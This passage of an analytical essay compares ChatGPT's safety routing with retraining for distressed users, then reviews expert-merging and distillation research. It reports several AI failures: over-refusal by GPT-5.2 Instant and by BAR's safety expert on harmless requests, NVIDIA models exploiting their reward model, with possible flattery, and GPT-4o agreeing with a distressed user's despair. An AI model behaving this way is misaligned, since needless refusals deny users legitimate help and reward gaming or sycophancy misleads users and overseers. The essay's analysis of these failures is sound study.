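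Turley mainly replied that the company wanted every answer to meet its published standards for model behaviour, and that it already routed difficult questions in the same way. OpenAI had also given itself 120 days to improve the safeguards. After users criticised it in a Reddit Q&A, the company said it had "a lot of feedback to work on", according to The Decoder. The Decoder added that these critics were unusually knowledgeable, whereas OpenAI had designed the safety router for the much larger group of users who never choose a model. People in that larger group would also be the least likely to ask which model was replying.

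Keeping everyone on one model doesn't stop complaints about excessive caution. OpenAI later admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant could seem preachy on sensitive topics and sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely. It tried to correct this in GPT-5.3 Instant.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

At the end of October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave figures for three kinds of conversation. A reply is "undesired" if it doesn't fully meet the company's guidelines, so the term covers minor lapses as well as dangerous answers.

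| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in live use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in hard tests, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
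| Acceptable replies in hard tests, October GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The drops in live use are measured against the 15 August version of GPT-5. OpenAI changed both the model and the routing between the two measurements, so the effect of routing can't be separated out. For self-harm, OpenAI credits the 65% drop to "additional safeguards and the improved model".

The clinicians' ratings are more useful for judging the switch that angered GPT-4o users, because they compare the two models involved, GPT-4o and the new GPT-5 chat model. On difficult conversations, the GPT-5 model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies. That is the likely benefit when the router correctly moves a distressed user from GPT-4o. However, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable.

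In one published example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The retrained model acknowledges the fear, then tells the user, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then suggests breathing exercises and people to contact. A single model comforts the user and contradicts the false belief in the same reply, which the Oxford team's warm models often failed to do.

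### Routing compared with retraining

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) allows a closer comparison. It gives scores for the original GPT-5 Instant, for GPT-5 Thinking, where ChatGPT initially sent distressed users, and for the retrained GPT-5 Instant. The table shows the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules in deliberately difficult test conversations.

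| Test | Instant, August | Thinking | Instant, retrained in October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 25.1 | 46.6 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8 | 81.2 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Self-harm intent | 89.3 | 95.9 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Self-harm instructions | 85.8 | 97.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 |

For delusions, psychosis and mania, routing every relevant message from the August model to GPT-5 Thinking would have cut failures from 74.9% to 53.4%, a reduction of about 29%. Retraining cut them to 5.6%, a reduction of more than 92%. For emotional reliance, retraining removed about 96% of the failures, while routing every relevant message would have removed 40%.

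A real router would achieve less. If it caught 70% of the messages about delusions and psychosis, the score would rise from 25.1% to only about 40%. After OpenAI retrained the default model, routing these messages to GPT-5 Thinking would have made the results worse. Under the break-even formula in the first section, even a perfect router can't help when the general model beats the specialist.

For self-harm, however, GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than the retrained model on both tests, which doesn't fit OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 Instant now performed just as well. Moving these conversations to the faster model may have made them slightly less safe, but the measurements aren't stable enough to be sure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two weeks earlier, shows the retraining raising the score for self-harm intent from 87.4% to 93.3%, while the November figures show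 no change. The August model's score for emotional reliance is also 50.7% in the October document but 68.8% in the November one.

The tests probably exaggerate the benefit of retraining. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model started at a disadvantage. The company also used the same guidelines to train the new model and to define a good reply. A gain from 25% to 94% is still too large for these biases to explain easily, but the 25% score doesn't mean that three in four ordinary conversations about delusions had gone wrong.

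Retraining might also have made the general model less accurate, as warmth training did in the Oxford experiments. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% for the August model to 44% for the October model, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. Chance could explain much of these small changes, and OpenAI may have changed other things in the same update. If the new training did reduce accuracy, the loss was far smaller than the average in the Oxford study.

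The disadvantage was clearer in the next version, GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI describes as more conversational. It scored about 6 points lower on the test of delusions and psychosis and 4 points lower on emotional reliance. Early measurements in live use suggested a slight improvement on delusions and psychosis and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. A separate model for distressed users would avoid the risk of interference, because the developer could leave it unchanged while updating the rest. OpenAI lists "routing to specific safer models" among the further measures it might take if results in live use were poor.

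### When distress appears gradually

In an invented conversation, a user has chosen GPT-4o to help with job applications. In their third message, they mention that they have slept badly since losing their job. In the eighth, they write that their friends would be better off without them. In the ninth, they ask for help with a note asking their sister to take the dog.

Switching at the third message would usually be a mistake. Many people who lose a job sleep badly, and few of them are in danger. The user would lose a familiar style of reply just as they had begun to confide, and might think they had said something wrong to cause the change.

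The eighth message should trigger a switch, and the router may well detect that. But the ninth looks harmless by itself. If the router considered only that message, it would return the user to GPT-4o, which might write a cheerful note about the dog. This could happen if routing is temporary and works message by message, as Turley described it. OpenAI did say that the router takes the context of the conversation into account, but it didn't specify in its announcements how much earlier messages count.

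A late switch also leaves the new model to correct any bad replies from GPT-4o while seeming to be the same assistant. By the ninth message, GPT-4o has written eight replies, and some may have agreed that the user's friends were tired of them. OpenAI's difficult tests resemble this situation because they typically use very long conversations that contain bad replies from earlier models. The scores in the last table therefore partly measure how well each model would recover after a late switch. GPT-5 Thinking failed more than half of the difficult tests on delusions and psychosis.

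Continuity has a value that can be put in numbers. Suppose the original model would give a safe reply 60% of the time and the replacement 90%, but a share d of users stop talking when the tone changes. The switch helps only if

0.90 × (1 − d) > 0.60,

so it does more harm than good if over a third of users leave. This counts every departure as a failure, which is too harsh if the user leaves to call a friend. OpenAI's posts and system cards do not report how many people stopped confiding after a switch, so the real cost is unknown. Retraining the model that the user is already talking to avoids this cost.

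OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could fall short in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a remedy that doesn't require switching models. The company trained ChatGPT to connect earlier signs of danger with later requests. It also trained a separate model to write "safety summaries", short factual notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. Polaris's specialist models pass information to its main model in much the same way.

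In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe replies improved by 50%. When the signs were spread across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39%. The post doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how many replies were still unsafe. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation, whereas needlessly switching models affects only one message.

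### What remained in late 2026

OpenAI gradually stopped using the router for its original purpose, sending difficult questions to a reasoning model. In December 2025, it stopped automatically switching users of the free and cheapest paid plans to such a model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* links the decision to people's expectation of fast answers. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the users who had objected most to losing it mid-conversation could no longer choose it.

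The models also became less separate. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol handled both quick replies and longer reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, work that OpenAI had previously divided between two models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). On 14 September, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for those subscribers too. But ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", according to the entry for that date in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

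In October, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still included a similar sentence. The November version omits the whole paragraph on automatic switching, including that sentence, but doesn't announce that safety routing has ended. Safety routing most likely continues in late 2026. Neither version names the model that takes over. GPT-6 Sol now handles every level of thinking from Instant to Extra High, so a safety switch that only raised the level would leave the user with the same model.

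Some routing now depends on the user's age as well as the message. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that ChatGPT directs people to a more protected version if it identifies them as under 18 or can't estimate their age confidently. Routing by age avoids changing the assistant's manner halfway through a difficult conversation, but a mistaken estimate affects every conversation until the user proves their age.

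## Experts trained apart and merged into one model: Branch-Adapt-Route

ChatGPT's safety router switched people between complete models, and many of them noticed. A mixture of experts avoids a visible switch because its router works inside a single network. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, April 2026) presents a way to train such experts separately, called Branch-Adapt-Route, or BAR. The researchers, from the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley, used BAR to add four skills to a finished chat model, then compared the result with retraining the whole model. BAR scored about as well overall as retraining, but it lost more of the original model's ability to chat.

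### How the experts are trained and joined

The researchers started from a model with 7 billion weights that had already finished its training to chat and follow instructions. Each layer of such a model consists mainly of an attention block, which lets each token draw on the rest of the text, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. In BAR, each expert has its own feed-forward networks, and all the experts share the rest of the model.

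One expert, the anchor, is a frozen copy of the original feed-forward networks and should preserve what the model could already do. The other four each learn one domain: mathematics, code, tool use (calling other software) or safety (refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones). These four start from a version of the model that predates its chat training. Each trains beside a copy of the anchor, separately from the other three.

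The training has up to three stages, and more of the shared layers can change at each stage. The first is mid-training, which continues the model's original training in predicting text, using up to 50 billion tokens from the new domain, while all the shared layers stay frozen. The second is fine-tuning, when the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back can also change. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, when every shared layer can change. Of the four separately trained experts, only the mathematics and code experts went through all three stages, so only those two had rewards of their own. The tool-use and safety experts had only fine-tuning.

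The gradual unfreezing was necessary. When the shared layers stayed frozen during fine-tuning, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its own test, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model with no training in tool use. Unfreezing the token layers raised its score to 46.4.

Unfreezing leaves each expert with a slightly different version of the shared layers, so the researchers average these versions when they join the experts. They then freeze everything except the router and train it on 5% of the fine-tuning examples, drawn from every domain. For each token x, the router gives each expert a share p, and the shares add up to 1. The output of the layer is

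y = p₀F₀(x) + p₁F₁(x) + p₂F₂(x) + p₃F₃(x) + p₄F₄(x),

where F₀ is the anchor and F₁ to F₄ are the new experts.

In the main tests, all five experts contributed to every token, so BAR did not hand mathematical questions to the mathematics expert alone. The finished model depends on blending the separately trained experts. When the researchers allowed only one expert per token, the mathematics score was 12.2, compared with 56.2 for all five experts and 23.6 for the original model. Using four experts worked almost as well as using five.

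### BAR compared with retraining

Morrison and colleagues tested each design on 19 benchmarks in seven categories and averaged the category scores to get an overall score. The table omits two categories, knowledge and reasoning, in which BAR scored within a point of the original model.

| Design | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
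| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Joint retraining, later stages only | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Joint retraining, including mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| Continued training, one domain after another | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Averaged specialists, no mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
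| Averaged specialists, after mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |

BAR scored 1.3 points higher than the general model retrained only in the later stages, and came within 1.4 points of full retraining. Full retraining is expensive and requires the original model from before mid-training, which a developer building on someone else's model may not have.

The retrained models were smaller than BAR, which runs five feed-forward networks in every layer while each of them has one. BAR's small lead over the first retrained model may therefore come from its extra weights and computation. Branch-Train-MiX, an earlier method that trains five complete models independently and then combines them, is a fairer comparison because it is closer to BAR in size. It was better than BAR at mathematics and tool use but much worse at code. Morrison and colleagues think its experts had diverged too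 much to combine well.

Drift also explains the score of 6.5. Averaging two models weight by weight works only if each weight still plays roughly the same role in both. After heavy mid-training on different domains, this was no longer true of the specialists, and the averaged model could hardly answer a question. Without mid-training, the specialists drifted less, and averaging them gave a working but mediocre model.

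### Forgetting between stages

A general model usually learns its skills in stages, and later stages can damage what it learned earlier. Safety is especially at risk because programs can't easily check whether a refusal was right, so safety training often ends with fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. BAR's safety expert never goes through those later stages. Morrison and colleagues consider its higher safety score consistent with this explanation.

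The evidence for it is thin. On safety, BAR scored 1.2 and 3.6 points higher than the two retrained models, but only 0.9 points higher than the model that learned the domains one after another, which gave that model the most opportunity to forget.

The average also combines two opposite kinds of mistake, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. On the four tests that mainly involve harmful requests, BAR averaged about 95 and the model retrained in the later stages about 91. The fifth test consists of harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. BAR scored 88.0 on it and the retrained model 98.8, so BAR's better results on harmful requests came with many more needless refusals. Such a refusal could do harm, for example when a parent asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a child.

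### Replacing one expert

BAR's clearest advantage is that a developer can improve one skill with little effect on the others. When Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with one trained using newer data and reinforcement learning, the combined model's code score rose 16.5 points to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than 2 points. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13 points and changed the other categories by about a point at most.

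This also saves work. If a developer adds four domains one at a time and retrains a general model on all the domains so far each time, the developer has to process 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domains' worth of data. BAR requires processing only four, plus the short router training.

In a conversational assistant, a developer could use this to update a medical expert while leaving one for comforting users unchanged. OpenAI had no such protection when GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on delusions and emotional reliance. But replacing BAR's anchor, which holds the original model's ability to converse, currently requires retraining every other expert.

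### The loss in chat

BAR's chat score, the average of two tests, fell from 48.9 to 38.7, while the two retrained models scored 43.9 and 43.2. BAR's win rate on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's replies to open-ended requests beat a reference model's, fell from 20.0% to 11.4%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether replies follow precise instructions, fell from 77.8% to 66.0%.

The frozen anchor did not prevent this because the reply depends on the sum of the old and new parts, as it does with an adapter. Most of the loss came with the first two experts. Adding mathematics lowered the chat score to 43.4, and adding code lowered it to 38.5.

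Averaging the attention blocks can't be the whole cause, because the anchor and the safety expert together scored only 38.1 for chat, even though the safety expert's training never changed those blocks. A more likely cause is that the new experts learned general conversation only from fine-tuning examples, whereas the original model had also been trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions.

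Chat counts for only a seventh of the overall score, so the score understates how much this matters for an assistant. If chat counted for more than about 32% and the other six categories shared the rest equally, the model retrained in the later stages would beat BAR.

The losses were far larger when an expert was trained only on its own domain. A mathematics expert fine-tuned on mathematics alone scored 15.7 for chat and 25.8 overall, below the original model's 31.3. Mixing in general examples raised its chat score to 40.9 and even improved its mathematics score, from 33.6 to 41.9. The same change raised the safety expert's chat score by 18 points and lowered its safety score by only 2. An expert in comforting people would probably need general data too, including medical and factual questions, so its training would overlap with the other experts'.

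Morrison and colleagues didn't train an expert for empathy or advice, and their chat tests don't measure either skill. The benchmark averages also give little information about consistency or rare serious failures. BAR therefore shows that separately trained parts can work inside one model, but not that they would make an assistant more reliable with distressed users.

### Merging models trained for honesty and harmlessness

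Honesty and harmlessness bear more directly on the conflict between truth and comfort than code and mathematics do. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers should train one model to be helpful, honest and harmless, or train a separate model for each aim and merge the models' weights.

Yang and colleagues used ten datasets in which people or models had marked one reply as better than another. The judgements in each dataset concerned either one of three aims or two of them together, which gave five kinds of judgement. The researchers trained a separate model on each kind and merged the five. They also trained a single model on a mixture of all the data. They scored the merged model and the single model by their average percentage improvement over the original model across the three aims.

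The best merge improved the average by 14.97% for Llama-3-8B and 3.36% for Mistral-7B, compared with 10.16% and 1.53% for the best mixture. The merging method mattered a great deal, as plain averaging gained only 7.39% for Llama and 0.04% for Mistral, less than the best mixture in both cases. Yang and colleagues designed the winning method themselves. It breaks each specialist's weight changes into their main components, emphasises the unusually large ones and reduces the overlap between specialists.

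The Mistral results are less encouraging for honesty, which Yang and colleagues measured with a test of made-up facts. Training for honesty alone raised the score from 62.2 to 65.2 but lowered harmlessness by about 5%. Training for harmlessness alone lowered the honesty score to 59.0. The best merge scored 61.5 for honesty, slightly below both the original model and the best mixture, so merging erased everything the honesty specialist had gained. A system that kept the specialists separate could have used the more honest one, if its router sent it the prompts where honesty mattered.

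Commercial developers also merge weights. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had different teams train experts in areas such as code, reasoning and safety. It then combined them with a weighted average,

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ,

where each θ is one expert's complete set of weights and the shares w add up to 1. Giving one expert a larger share therefore reduces the share of at least one other. Cohere found that this usually improved the first expert's domain, while the damage elsewhere was much harder to predict.

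Cohere also found "collisions", in which one expert made others worse. Even small differences in style or formatting between the experts' training data could cause them. To prevent collisions, Cohere gave each expert a little data from other domains, and concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than the best performance from each. It also started every expert from the same instruction-following model, so that they could all use the special tokens for tasks such as calling tools and kept more of their ability to handle long texts. Even with a dedicated safety expert, the largest improvement in answering safely and helpfully came from a final polishing stage.

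### Specialists as teachers

By 2026, several developers were using specialist models to train a general model and leaving the specialists out of the product. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained specialists with their own data and rewards, then used more than ten of them to teach a single model. This replaced the stage in which its previous model practised different skills together by reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) both explain why developers wanted an alternative to such joint training or to simple merging, describing a "see-saw" effect in which improving one skill makes another worse.

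The technique is called on-policy distillation. The general model, or student, writes its own reply to a prompt. The specialist for that kind of prompt then calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at the same point. In a common version, the training signal for each token is

A = log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability).

Suppose the student is replying to the message about chest pain and writes "ambulance", which it had given a probability of 0.2. If a medical specialist gives the word 0.6, A is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the word more likely. If the student writes "rest", which it had given 0.4, and the specialist gives it 0.05, A is about −2.1 and training makes the word less likely. The student gets a correction at every token and practises recovering from its own mistakes, whereas fine-tuning on the specialist's replies would show it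 only the specialist's text.

The fullest comparison of ways to combine specialists is *MOPD* (2026), by Ma, Wei and colleagues at Peking University and Xiaomi. They trained specialists in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering from one Qwen model with 30 billion weights, then measured how much of the specialists' improvement over that model each method preserved, averaged over the three skills.

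| Way of combining the skills | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|
| Distillation from the specialists | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all skills together | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' changes in weights | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' replies | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one skill after another | 78% |
| Plain averaging of weights | 33% |

Training the skills one after another caused forgetting again. The model learned mathematics second and software engineering third, and its mathematics got worse during the third stage. It ended with only 57% of the mathematics specialist's gain.

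Joint training did nearly as well as distillation, solving 48.8% of the software problems compared with 50.4%, and it was slightly better on one of the two mathematics tests. The bigger practical benefit of training specialists separately may be that teams can develop them in parallel and repeat one failed run without affecting the rest.

There may be little reason to keep the specialists once a student has learned from them. Ma and colleagues also applied the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model with 309 billion weights, and the student equalled or beat its teachers on five of seven tests. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model taught by twelve specialists, describes each specialist as "neither balanced nor deployable alone".

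### Separate teachers for chat and facts

NVIDIA has come closest to rewarding pleasant conversation and factual accuracy separately. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company trained one teacher model for chat, using another model to judge which of two replies was better. It trained a second teacher to follow instructions and be factually accurate, rewarding it for declining to answer when unsure. The second teacher also received some training on human preferences to keep its replies helpful.

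The student kept most of what the factuality teacher had learned. Its score on a test of avoiding made-up answers rose from 46.3 before distillation to 78.7, compared with 87.0 for the teacher. Its score on a test of longer conversations rose from 60.3 to 63.8, slightly above the teacher's 63.3. Separate incentives during training can therefore improve a single model that handles every turn.

The chat teacher shows a danger of rewarding a model separately for pleasing people. NVIDIA noticed that as its models became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the model that scored their replies, so it built a larger and better scoring model. But an assistant rewarded for comforting people could learn to exploit its scoring model in the same way, perhaps by flattering the user.

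Distillation also works poorly when a specialist has learned to write in a way that the student never would. On a very hard exam, NVIDIA's student closed only 17% of the gap with its reasoning teacher, probably because the teacher had learned from worked solutions that the student had never seen. For office tasks, brief fine-tuning on data like the teacher's largely fixed the problem, raising the student's final score from 35.3 to 46.7. Distilling a specialist in comforting people might require the same preparation if the specialist was trained on unusual conversations, such as therapy transcripts.

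NVIDIA recombined the two aims in its next large model, Super. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a single "alignment teacher" trained both to write replies that people prefer and to decline when unsure. Super won 52.7% of comparisons on NVIDIA's chat benchmark, compared with 34.3% for Ultra, but its score for avoiding made-up answers was lower, at 70.0 compared with 77.9. Super has less than a quarter as many weights as Ultra, and NVIDIA changed much else, so the combined teacher may not have caused either difference.

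The order of training mattered too. Some of Super's skills peaked after a few steps of distillation and then declined, while chat improved slowly. NVIDIA therefore ran a second round focused on chat and vision. For mathematics, code and other skills the student had already learned, it used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher, so that training would pull the student back if it drifted. This copy serves the same purpose as BAR's anchor, but NVIDIA discards it after training.

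With distillation, routing happens during training instead of during the conversation. In Solar Open 2, the developers sent each practice prompt to only one of the twelve teachers, which included separate specialists in human preference, safety and declining to answer. A message like the one about chest pain needs several of these specialists at once. If it goes to the human-preference teacher, the student may learn to soothe the user but not to mention the ambulance. The student might still combine what it learned from different teachers, but the training wouldn't directly reward it for doing so. To reward both in one reply, a developer would need a teacher that can both comfort and inform, and that teacher would be a general model.
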